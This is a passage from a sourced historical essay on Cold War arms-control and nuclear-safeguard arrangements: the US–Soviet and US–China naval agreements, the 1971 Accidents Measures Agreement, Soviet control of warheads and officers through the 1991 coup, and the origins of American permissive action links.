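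The agreement survived the episode. In June 1989 the two countries signed a wider accord on dangerous military activities, modeled on the naval one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had suggested a similar accord in 1987, so the bumping did not inspire it. The new accord covered accidental or emergency entry into the other side's territory, which would not have included the *Yorktown*'s deliberate entry. The two governments settled the quarrel in September 1989 with a joint statement that adopted a shared reading of innocent passage.

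Western navies evidently thought the model worth copying. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Britain signed in 1986 and Turkey, the last, in 2004. The American agreement was still in force at its fiftieth anniversary in 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

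### A similar agreement with China

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. They reused many of the 1972 provisions, including yearly talks whose details stay private, but left out the special signals.

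The talks did not stop the confrontations. In March 2001 a Chinese frigate ordered the survey ship USNS *Bowditch* out of the Yellow Sea, and the collision near Hainan followed a week later. Officials discussed both cases under the 1998 agreement that autumn and winter. On March 8, 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the *Impeccable*'s towed cable and then stopped in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) concluded that the 1998 agreement was "evidently inadequate" and called for one like the 1972 agreement.

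Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 agreement, argues against such a treaty, partly because it would treat the Chinese navy as an equal, which he thought it clearly was not. That argument is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. His other objections are stronger. Most of the Chinese vessels and aircraft that harassed American ships between 2005 and 2009 belonged to civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind. The two governments also disagree about the law. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast, while the United States considers such surveillance lawful. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over a narrow strip of the Black Sea, but this one covers most of the waters where American and Chinese forces meet.

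For the same reason, changing the legal form of the 1998 agreement would probably achieve little. Jones (2019), a serving American naval officer, wanted the two governments to sign it again at a higher level, like the 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow. But a more senior signature would not settle whether the *Impeccable* had a right to be there.

In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It supplied the signals and radio phrases missing from the 1998 agreement, and it discourages crews from aiming weapons at each other. It is voluntary and does not cover coast guards or fishing fleets. The two countries included it in a memorandum later that year and added rules for aircraft in 2015. Their captains can now communicate easily, but in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer still came within about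 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* near a reef that China claims. The Chinese captain wanted the *Decatur* to leave, and the code helped him communicate that demand but did not resolve the conflict. Some analysts now propose similar rules for autonomous ships and aircraft.

The yearly talks with China have also been easier to interrupt. China canceled them in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In 1980, the Pentagon had gone ahead with talks in Moscow because it wanted to complain about the *Harlan County*. China's main complaint is that American forces operate near its coast at all, and naval officers cannot resolve that in a meeting. The two militaries met in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November, but the legal dispute remained unresolved.

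## What did the superpowers promise about accidental and unauthorized nuclear use?

On September 30, 1971, eight months before they agreed on the naval rules of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, often called the Accidents Measures Agreement. Its nine short articles don't limit any weapons. The agreement dealt with things neither government could see, such as how the other guarded its missile silos and controlled its launch crews, whereas naval officers could see for themselves whether the other side followed the 1972 rules.

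### What each side wanted

The agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the two governments negotiated limits on long-range missiles and defenses against them. In the early sessions, the delegations found that both governments worried about accidental war.

On April 30, 1970, Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation in Vienna, explained Moscow's proposals. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, summarized them in a telegram, which the editors quote in a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970). Semenov wanted the two countries to guard against accidental and unauthorized launches, both separately and together, and to agree on what to do if one occurred. He also wanted measures to keep a third country from starting a war between them through a "provocative attack". His only concrete example was a limit on where submarines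 carrying nuclear missiles could patrol. This might have given each side more warning of a launch, but it would also have restricted the weapons most likely to survive a first strike.

The Americans were wary of doing anything jointly. In May, on instructions from Washington, their delegation revised a draft statement so that it could not be read as suggesting joint systems against accidental or unauthorized launches. The Americans also wanted to say that neither country should feel compelled to rely on launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead lands. A false alarm is most dangerous under such a policy. Semenov said on May 15 that one of his earlier statements concerned missile defenses and missiles with several warheads, not accidents. The final agreement does not mention launch on warning.

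The proposal about third countries had larger political consequences. A third country might, for example, fire a missile at one superpower, which would then blame the other. Semenov pursued the idea in a note he handed to Smith at a concert. According to the State Department's record of a July 9 meeting, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the note seemed almost to propose an alliance against countries that had committed provocative acts. Kissinger expected no great difficulty over the technical means of notification, but thought that some of the cooperation Moscow was suggesting would change the postwar international order.

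Dobrynin backed down at once. He said that the delegation in Vienna had written the clause, that he had doubted its wisdom himself, and that Moscow would drop it if Washington objected. But he also said that an agreement on provocative attack was the major political fact for the Soviet Union. Moscow may have cared more about being seen to reach an understanding with Washington than about the wording of any clause.

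Both sides probably had China in mind. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and the index to the U.S. Department of State's volume of SALT documents lists provocative attacks under China. When Nixon read about a related Soviet proposal in June 1970, for missile defenses against third countries, he wrote "very significant! China" beside it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. An American promise to act with Moscow against provocateurs would have been awkward a year later, when Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing.

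A dispute over the rest of SALT also delayed the agreement. In July 1970 Moscow offered to sign an accord on accidents and missile defenses immediately and leave offensive missiles for later. Kissinger accepted measures against accidental war in principle, but he refused the offer because the United States wanted to limit offensive and defensive weapons together. In the summer of 1971 the White House let the accident agreement go ahead on its own. Its August 4 instruction, printed in the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), authorized an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without a Senate vote. Officials still had to consult Congress and the allies before the signing.

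The signed text left out the joint measures, the patrol limits and the clause on third countries. Its preamble instead assures other countries that the agreement is in no way contrary to their interests. A separate 1973 agreement contained a weaker version of the Soviet idea, committing the two governments to consult when there is a danger of nuclear confrontation between them or with another country.

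### What the articles require

The duties below come from the text published by the U.S. Department of State.

| Article | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintain and improve safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use | Always, but each government decides what improvement is necessary |
| 2 | Notify the other side immediately; the weapon's owner must also try to disarm or destroy it | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involves a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war |
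| 3 | Notify the other side immediately | Warning systems detect unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, and this could lead to nuclear war |
| 4 | Give advance notice of a missile launch | The planned flight goes beyond the country's own territory towards the other side |
| 5 | Avoid actions that the other side could misinterpret; each side may also give or request information | Other unexplained nuclear incidents |
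| 6 | Use mainly the hotline for urgent messages | The situation needs prompt clarification |
| 7 | Consult on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments | Both governments agree to talk |

Under Articles 8 and 9, the agreement has unlimited duration and took effect when it was signed. Unlike the naval agreement, it requires no yearly meeting.

### A stray missile under the agreement

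Suppose that in 1975 the Soviet Union plans to test a missile by firing it over the Pacific towards empty ocean north of Hawaii. Article 4 requires Moscow to tell Washington beforehand, because the missile will leave Soviet territory and fly towards the United States. The article sets no deadline for the notice and does not specify what it must contain. A test that ended on the Soviet peninsula of Kamchatka would require no notice.

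On the day of the test, a wiring fault launches a second missile with a live warhead. Under Article 2, Moscow must tell Washington immediately and make every effort to destroy the missile or render it harmless. If the missile has no device to destroy it in flight, Moscow can do everything the article requires and still fail to stop it. The duties would be the same if an officer had fired the missile without orders, so Moscow does not have to find the cause before warning Washington.

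American sensors now show two missiles where Washington expected one. Article 3 obliges Washington to report the unidentified missile to Moscow, which may not yet know about the accident. If an American radar in Alaska loses its data line at the same moment and Washington sees signs of interference, Washington must report that too, even if it suspects the Soviets are responsible. Moscow can then deny involvement, but it also learns that an American radar may not be working, which gives a government good reason to hesitate before sending the report.

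Both messages should go over the hotline. The missile will land within about half an hour, so a useful warning would have to go out much faster than the messages of June 1967 and would probably be just a sentence or two long. Washington would also have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had launched a real attack could claim an accident to delay the American response. Radar would help, because a single missile looks very different from an attempt to destroy the American arsenal.

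Now suppose the warhead falls into the sea without exploding. The risk of war has mostly passed, but ships from both navies set out to look for it, and each navy may wonder what the other is doing there. If no duty under Article 2 or 3 still applies, Article 5 requires both governments to avoid actions that the other might misread. Washington may ask about the warhead's condition, but the article does not oblige Moscow to answer. Less urgent messages can go through diplomats.

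Later, American officials will want to know what went wrong in the silo. They can propose consultations under Article 7, but Moscow may decline. Article 1 requires Moscow to make whatever repairs it thinks necessary, but does not give American officials the right to inspect the wiring.

### Has either side sent a warning under it?

The State Department's history of the agreement describes the negotiations and the text but mentions no warning sent under Article 2 or 3. This is only weak evidence that none was sent, because such a warning would normally go over the hotline, and governments have kept most hotline messages secret.

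In October 1986, an explosion and fire crippled the Soviet submarine K-219, which was carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic near Bermuda. Soviet officials promptly told the United States and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. If that was true, Article 2 did not strictly require the warning. It is unclear whether the officials believed they were acting under Article 2, but they did what its drafters had hoped for. They also had other reasons to be open. Their silence about the Chernobyl nuclear disaster had drawn worldwide criticism that spring, and the American military was likely to notice a burning submarine so close to its coast.

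The false alarm of November 9, 1979, is less encouraging, because Washington apparently did not use the hotline even though Article 3 seems meant to cover this kind of event. A simulated attack had got into the live warning computers. A lawyer could argue that the United States owed Moscow no warning because no sensor had detected an object, but that distinction would not have mattered to a Soviet commander who noticed American forces preparing for war.

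The 1988 agreement on launch notifications closed the gap in Article 4 of the 1971 agreement by requiring at least 24 hours' notice of missile launches in any direction. The two governments also reaffirmed their 1971 obligations in it, according to the text reproduced in Russian Life (2009).

### Is a promise worth making if nobody can check it?

The main objection to the agreement is that each government judges its own safeguards. Under Article 1, a government could leave its locks and launch procedures unchanged for 20 years and still comply, if it considered them good enough. The text sets no minimum standard and provides for no reports or inspections. The duty to warn has a similar weakness, because a government that has had an accident decides for itself whether the accident could lead to war. If the accident is embarrassing, the government has an obvious reason to decide that there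 is no such risk. The same objection applies to the 2024 statement by the United States and China that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

But inspections would have been hard to accept in 1971. To confirm that an officer could not fire a missile without authorization, a foreign inspector would have had to learn how the crew receives and confirms its orders. An enemy who knew this might also work out how to block a valid order. Each side would therefore have had to weaken its positive control to prove that its negative control was good. Both could sign the pledge in Article 1 largely because it required neither to reveal any secrets.

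Governments also have their own reasons to keep the most important of these promises. If a Soviet missile were flying towards an American city by mistake, Soviet leaders would want the US government to know that. They also wanted their own officers to obey orders, whether or not they had a treaty with the United States. But if both governments would have acted the same way without the agreement, it changed little, and its defenders have to show what it added.

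The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents may have made the subject easier to raise. An American who asked about Soviet launch procedures in 1960 would have been suspected of spying, but after 1971 he could ask how Moscow was carrying out a signed agreement. In December 1972 the two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body for discussing how the SALT agreements and the accident agreement were working. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter within days of the 1979 false alarm. He could have done so without any agreement, but the agreement made it hard for the Americans to reply that their warning system did not concern him.

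The pledge may also have helped officials argue within their own government for money for safeguards. Military commanders can resent an extra lock or a second guard because it slows them down, but an official who wanted one could now point out that the government had promised to improve its safeguards. It is hard to know whether anyone won such an argument, because much of the planning for warhead security was secret. The duty to send warnings was probably more valuable than the pledge on safeguards, because it specified in advance what officials should report and which channel they should use.

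### What later agreements copied and changed

France reached a similar agreement with Moscow in 1976, and Britain did so in 1977. Both agreements again required each government to maintain the safeguards it judged necessary and to report a dangerous nuclear incident at once, but they left out advance notice of missile launches.

India and Pakistan made larger changes in their agreement of February 2007. They kept the self-judged pledge but applied it to accidents, without mentioning unauthorized use. They also added a duty to report any accident that could spread radioactive fallout, even if it created no risk of war. That duty made sense for neighbors, since wind could carry fallout across the border within hours. Unlike the 1971 agreement, which has no end date, theirs lasted five years at a time, so the two governments had to decide regularly whether to renew it.

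## How did Soviet leaders keep control of their own warheads and officers?

The 1971 agreement left each government to guard its own nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders had been doing this for more than 20 years by then, partly because they feared the United States and partly because they worried that their own army might one day turn on them. A disloyal general would be even more dangerous with a nuclear warhead, and the Communist Party had itself come to power in 1917 with the help of mutinous soldiers and sailors.

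### Who held the warheads

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the Soviet nuclear industry stored, assembled and delivered nuclear weapons during their first decade, and would hand them to the military only when necessary. The earliest weapons came in parts that specialist crews had to assemble. Lavrenty Beria, who had earlier run Stalin's secret police, was in charge of the bomb project until 1953.

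The military took custody of warheads through the 12th Main Directorate of the Defense Ministry, a separate organization whose troops store, move and service them. Podvig dates the handover to 1958. Handler (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*, traces the directorate to a department that began studying American nuclear weapons in 1947. He says it belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operates land-based missiles, from 1959 until 1974. These dates are mostly consistent if the department existed for about a decade before it received any warheads.

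But the directorate had its name and its place in the ministry before 1974. On September 8, 1962, the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, addressed a memorandum to the head of the ministry's 12th Main Directorate, according to the notes to Kramer (1995), *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*. The directorate also handled all the warhead work for Cuba that year, according to a Soviet account published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

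The role of the KGB, the security police, is less clear. An informant told the CIA (1963) that KGB troops guarded the warhead depots and escorted warheads by rail to the units that would use them. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also said that KGB troops guarded the depots, but he said the depots belonged to the army's artillery directorate. Handler also cites a 1974 book by the journalist John Barron, which claims that the KGB kept custody of the warheads until the late 1960s. This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's account, which draws on the 12th Main Directorate's own published history. Most likely, KGB soldiers guarded the depots and trains while Defense Ministry specialists held the weapons. Even so, an army officer who wanted a warhead would have had to get past armed guards who did not answer to the army.

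In 1960, a Soviet bomber pilot who wanted to start a nuclear war would have needed help from another organization with its own commanders, the 12th Main Directorate, which held the bombs. To arm a bomber regiment, the General Staff, which directed Soviet forces, would send an order with an authorization code, and the officers who received it would check the code against a copy they had been given in advance. The directorate's troops would then take the bombs out of storage, drive them to a designated point and load them onto the aircraft. Until then the pilots had no nuclear weapons, and Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with them on board.

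This strengthened negative control but weakened positive control, because a surprise attack could have destroyed the bombers before anyone armed them. Soviet planners apparently expected a crisis to give them time to get ready.

Separate storage did not work everywhere. Ships' crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles when they put to sea. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to deploy long-range missiles in silos. These had to be ready at short notice, so the specialists installed the warhead and then handed the armed missile to its crew. Separate storage remains the rule for other weapons. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) reports that the 12th Main Directorate still handles every weapon not attached to a missile or aircraft, and that one base's main depot is more than 1,000 kilometers away.

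### Watching the officers

The party also tried to keep officers from wanting to disobey. Its Main Political Administration, which had the standing of a Central Committee department, ran political work throughout the armed forces. Every sizable unit had a political officer, who lectured the troops, looked after their morale and reported on their mood. During the civil war, and again early in the Second World War, political officers had to countersign the commander's orders. Stalin ended that arrangement in October 1942 and made them the commander's deputies.

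The great majority of officers belonged to the party or its youth league. An officer needed a good political report to be promoted, and one expelled from the party could expect his career to end. The KGB also had its own counterintelligence departments inside the armed forces. These departments recruited informers among the troops and reported to the KGB, so a commander could not stop a report about himself.

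Even a popular commander could lose his post quickly. In June 1957 Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, helped Khrushchev defeat rivals who were trying to remove him. That October Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, and the party accused him of weakening its authority over the armed forces.

Western scholars disagreed about how much of this supervision the party needed. Roman Kolkowicz, in *The Soviet Military and the Communist Party* (1967), described a lasting conflict between officers, who wanted to run their profession by its own standards, and the party, which wanted obedience and used political officers to enforce it. Timothy Colton replied in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979) that political officers usually worked with their commanders and often took their side. Both lived in the same garrisons and were judged by their unit's performance. In his view the army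 stayed loyal mainly because the party gave it money, prestige and a large say in military affairs.

The Soviet army never overthrew the government, as Colton's argument would predict. But officers who resented the party and knew that informers were listening might not have rebelled either. The mutiny on the frigate *Storozhevoy* in November 1975 supports Colton's argument, at least against the idea that political officers were reliable watchdogs. The ship's political officer, Valery Sablin, locked up the captain and put to sea from Riga, hoping to start a new revolution. Soviet aircraft had to bomb the ship to stop it. Since even a political officer could mutiny, it made sense to have physical barriers around the warheads as well.

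### Cuba, 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union sent nuclear weapons to Cuba under the command of General Issa Pliev. They included 36 warheads for medium-range missiles, as well as shorter-range tactical weapons meant for the battlefield. American officials did not know about the tactical warheads during the crisis. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had planned the operation, revealed them at a conference in Havana in January 1992, and scholars have argued ever since about who controlled them, according to a briefing book from the National Security Archive.

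In early September 1962 Malinovsky considered letting Pliev fire the tactical missiles at an American invasion force if Pliev lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defense. Staff officers drafted the order, but Malinovsky never signed it. On October 22 and 25 he cabled Pliev not to use any nuclear weapon without Moscow's explicit permission.

On October 26 Pliev asked for more freedom anyway, apparently to move warheads closer to the missiles and to prepare the tactical missiles for launch if the Americans landed. Scholars do not have the text of his telegram, but Kramer reconstructs it from Moscow's reply and later testimony. Moscow immediately refused both requests.

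Gribkov later claimed that Pliev had already ordered several warheads out of storage, but told Kramer in 1994 that he could not be certain. Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who ran the storage site, said no warhead ever left it. He also said his officers would have needed their own special codes to release one, in addition to the orders the missile crews needed from the General Staff. Beloborodov had a reputation to protect, but he was there, and Pliev's deputy supported his account.

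Pliev therefore had no authority to fire, but the weapons had no locks to stop him. He could have fired them if the storage officers and missile crews had agreed to help. The safeguards held for the few days of the crisis, but they were never tested under American fire with no line to Moscow. Soviet troops did break another rule on October 27, when they shot down an American U-2 spy plane although their orders allowed them to fire only on attacking aircraft.

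Four Soviet submarines were also operating near Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo in its crew's custody. Vadim Orlov, who served on the submarine B-59, later said that its captain ordered the torpedo readied while American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force him to surface. Orlov said that other officers, notably Vasily Arkhipov, calmed the captain down. Some veterans dispute the story. Whether or not it is true, separate storage could not have protected against an exhausted captain who already had the weapon on board.

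### Warheads on allied territory

Fidel Castro gave Moscow another reason to keep tight control of its warheads. On October 26 he urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev had earlier considered putting Castro in command of the Soviet tactical forces on the island. Even after agreeing on October 28 to withdraw the longer-range missiles, the Soviet government spent about ten days planning to leave the tactical weapons in Cuba. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012), Soviet instructors would have trained the Cubans to use the launchers while Soviet troops kept the warheads, and Moscow might eventually have handed those over too. The Soviet government then changed its mind and took the tactical weapons home.

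The Soviet Union sold its Warsaw Pact allies aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but kept the warheads itself. Secret agreements in the 1960s provided for Soviet storage sites in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, including about 16 in East Germany alone. A senior Czechoslovak officer recalled that nobody from his side could enter the sites. In a war, the allied units assigned to fire the weapons would have come under direct Soviet command.

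Romania and Czechoslovakia asked for a say in the use of nuclear weapons in 1965 and 1966, and Hungary joined them in July 1966. The Soviet government refused to adopt anything like NATO's dual-key system, which required both an American officer and an officer of the host country to consent before certain weapons could be used. It had good reason to doubt its allies. In October 1963 the Romanian foreign minister had secretly told the United States that his country would stay neutral in a war that began over something like the missiles in Cuba. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, disclosed this in a note printed with Kramer's article, and believed that Moscow never found out.

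Kramer argues that without the Cuban crisis Soviet leaders might have accepted a dual-key system. He admits that the decisive documents in Moscow were still closed. Some of the agreements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia also predate the crisis, so Cuba may only have hardened an existing policy. His second reason for the refusal is that East German leaders might have hesitated to turn their key if Moscow had ordered a strike on West Germany. Sole Soviet custody prevented the allies from either using the weapons themselves or blocking their use.

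### Locks and launch orders

Once the Soviet Union kept armed missiles in silos, warheads were no longer stored apart from the crews. Kramer writes that it began fitting electronic locks to its strategic missiles in the second half of the 1960s, and that tactical weapons had them by the early to mid-1970s. He cites no document for these dates, and Podvig says only that such devices came "much later" than the late 1950s. The timing is plausible, though, because the locks appeared on missiles just as crews took custody of live warheads.

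Podvig learned from Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet missile program, that the command system's designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could have tested whether the system met this target, but it shows how seriously the designers took the problem.

In peacetime the system physically could not carry out a launch order until the national leadership issued a preliminary command, which connected the communication channels. Only then could a launch order, with its codes, reach the missiles. Podvig thinks the general secretary of the party almost certainly needed others to take part in the decision, probably the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the system also would not accept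 a launch order until the early-warning network had reported a missile attack. To strike first, the general secretary and the defense minister would have had to order officers at the central command post to create that report by hand. The chapter warns that almost no official information about the system is public, so some of these details may be wrong.

Control was so centralized that an attack on Moscow might have prevented any retaliation. To address this risk, the Soviet Union built a backup system called Perimeter instead of letting officers in the field decide whether to retaliate. Perimeter entered service in the 1980s, and Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

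Perimeter used command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They flew over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without their crews doing anything. A reserve command post could launch the command rockets only if the leaders had authorized it in advance, the post had lost contact with them, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

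Soviet designers considered having the rockets launch automatically if nobody canceled the countdown. The leadership rejected the idea, partly because the process might have been impossible to stop after a false alarm. Documents that Podvig cites indicate that the system never operated in this mode, so a person in the command post would still have had to decide whether to launch. How much freedom that person had is unknown. Perimeter strengthened positive control in a way that suited a government wary of its officers, because the government could promise retaliation without giving hundreds of commanders the right to fire.

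### August 1991

Soviet leaders designed all of these arrangements to guard against lower-ranking personnel. But on August 18, 1991, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, while he was on vacation in Crimea.

Gorbachev had with him the Cheget, a briefcase with a portable terminal for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff had the other two. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) translates the duty officers' later testimony to prosecutors. At 4:32 p.m. all their main lines went dead. The senior officer, Vladimir Kirillov, asked General Valentin Varennikov, one of the coup plotters, what was happening. Varennikov said that this was how it should be, that it would last 24 hours and that the president knew. The KGB controlled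 the telephone lines and the gates, so Kirillov could not call Moscow or change shifts. The next day his superiors ordered the team back to Moscow with the briefcase, after erasing its memory.

Accounts differ on whether the plotters could have launched a nuclear strike. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow switched off the other two briefcases once Gorbachev's had dropped out, and that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force had agreed to block any orders from the plotters. Sokov, in *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability*, thinks instead that the remaining briefcases gained full powers when the president went silent, so their holders could raise the alert level and answer an attack. He is unsure whether they could have launched a strike without being attacked first.

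Sokov's evidence is a rise in the alert level on August 19. A submarine commander recalled that missile submarines of the Northern Fleet went on alert. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk said that the 12th Main Directorate's troops loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft, something he had never seen before, and that the crews received sealed codes for arming them. Even if both men remembered accurately, their accounts do not prove that anyone used a briefcase. According to the 2001 chapter, the General Staff could order some alert measures by itself. The plotters may therefore have been able to put bombs on aircraft without being able to launch the missiles. Tsypkin's sources are also closer to the events. Sokov writes that Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who headed the unit responsible for the briefcases, flew to Crimea to fetch Gorbachev's briefcase, but Boldyrev told prosecutors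 that he arranged its return by telephone.

Either way, Gorbachev lost control of his nuclear forces for about three days, although no lock failed. The KGB had spent decades watching officers on the leader's behalf, and the officers had learned not to argue with it. When its chairman turned against the leader, they mostly did as they were told. In response, Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, took the leaders' bodyguards and telephone lines away from the KGB within months.

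### What could outsiders add?

Soviet leaders feared their own officers, so they did not need a foreign rival to persuade them that control mattered. By the time American officials spoke publicly about coded locks in 1962, the Soviet Union already had separate storage for warheads, a special corps of custodians and the KGB at the depots. An American idea could at most help it do with a device what it was already doing by guarding warheads and storing them separately. That might have saved years of work or very little, depending on how far Soviet engineers had got. Because Soviet leaders already wanted this control, they had no political objection to using a good idea, as they would have had to a limit on their missiles.

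The Soviet government could also accept advice much more easily than it could explain what the advice was for. According to Podvig, it never tried to tell the United States how its launch procedures worked, although the delays built into them might have reassured American planners. Outsiders who wanted to help would have had to guess what the Soviet controls lacked.

Soviet leaders also acted without prompting when the danger changed. In January 1990, during violent unrest in Azerbaijan, armed nationalists reportedly tried to seize nuclear weapons near Baku, though the accounts are fragmentary and partly anonymous. Moscow moved the weapons out and then withdrew tactical warheads from most of the other Soviet republics in near-total secrecy. Sokov found that the hasty withdrawal left some depots overfilled and the bookkeeping in poor shape.

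Money and equipment could ease those practical problems. They could also ease many of the problems that Bruce Blair, an American specialist on Soviet nuclear command, described in the late 1990s to the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States. He reported demoralized troops, corrupt senior officers and a control system badly in need of repair. The old system had relied on a feared KGB and an army that the state could afford to pay. Without them, Russia wanted control of its warheads as much as before but had far more use for outside help.

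## What is a permissive action link, and what did the United States tell the Soviet Union about it?

The Soviet Union kept its early warheads apart from the pilots who would use them, but by 1960 allied air forces in Western Europe had aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs already on board. American soldiers were supposed to keep custody of those bombs, but sometimes the only guard was one man with a rifle. The United States developed the coded lock, which Americans call a permissive action link or PAL, in response to this problem.

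### A sentry on the runway

Late in 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, toured bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. A history of the permissive action link on Columbia University's website describes what they found in Germany and Turkey, though the exact details are hazy. An aircraft stood on the runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and fully operational nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

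The committee doubted that the arrangement was legal. It asked whether the United States had "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to a National Security Archive commentary that OpEdNews reposted. After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the NATO allies, and engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, began rushing to build coded locks.

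The worry became more concrete in April 1961, when French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle. The French government exploded a nuclear test device there, reportedly so that the rebels could not seize it. There was also some concern about American officers, though less. A general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, later said he used to worry about whether Power was stable.

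### Wiesner's memorandum

On May 29, 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a review of what the locks could do and how soon. The review is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), the order Kennedy issued a week later.

Wiesner listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Protecting the weapons from a single deranged person.
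2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority during a crisis or a battle.
4. Making sure that the weapons would be useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized them by force.

He thought existing measures already met the first objective, at least partly. No available lock could fully meet the fourth, because anyone who stole a weapon would have time to work around the lock. Meeting it would require a weapon that destroyed itself if tampered with, which nobody had built yet.

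The available equipment was fairly crude. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened when it received a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take this lock, technicians would fit an ordinary combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. Troops would keep the plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a tiny weapon that troops might carry close to the front line.

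How much control the locks gave would depend on who held the unlocking codes. If a distant headquarters held them, the troops beside a weapon could not fire it until headquarters sent the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon held the code, the weapon was as ready to fire as it had been without a lock. Kennedy could therefore order the locks at once, decide later who would hold the codes, and release them to the field in an emergency. Wiesner argued that sending a code should be possible wherever a commander could send an order to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff understood that this was true in peacetime but not after an enemy strike on the headquarters.

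Wiesner described five programs of increasing size. The smallest would have covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, usually four per squadron. The largest would have covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including American weapons in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. He estimated that the smallest program would finish in June 1963 and the largest in August 1964.

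Kennedy chose the largest option. He also ordered urgent research on more advanced locks and told the secretary of defense to consult the secretary of state about possible political problems. Fitting locks to American weapons as well had a diplomatic advantage, because Washington did not have to tell its allies that only their pilots needed supervision.

### Resistance and delay

The Joint Chiefs objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that readiness mattered more for the weapons in Europe. The engineers had first called their device a "prescribed action link". They changed "prescribed" to "permissive", which sounded less restrictive, partly to please the military.

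The officers eventually accepted the locks because locked weapons gave them more freedom. In a crisis, they could spread the weapons over many sites, so that an enemy could not destroy or capture them all at once, and still control whether anyone used them. Because the locks made wider deployment acceptable, they were not purely a gain for safety.

Installation took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without the president's explicit permission. Columbia University's history repeats a claim that some locks were in service by that month. A few early locks may have been, but Wiesner had expected even the smallest program to take until the following summer.

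An order of March 1963 gave the project the highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, a catalogue of declassified papers. But the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) shows installations still scheduled for 1964 to 1966.

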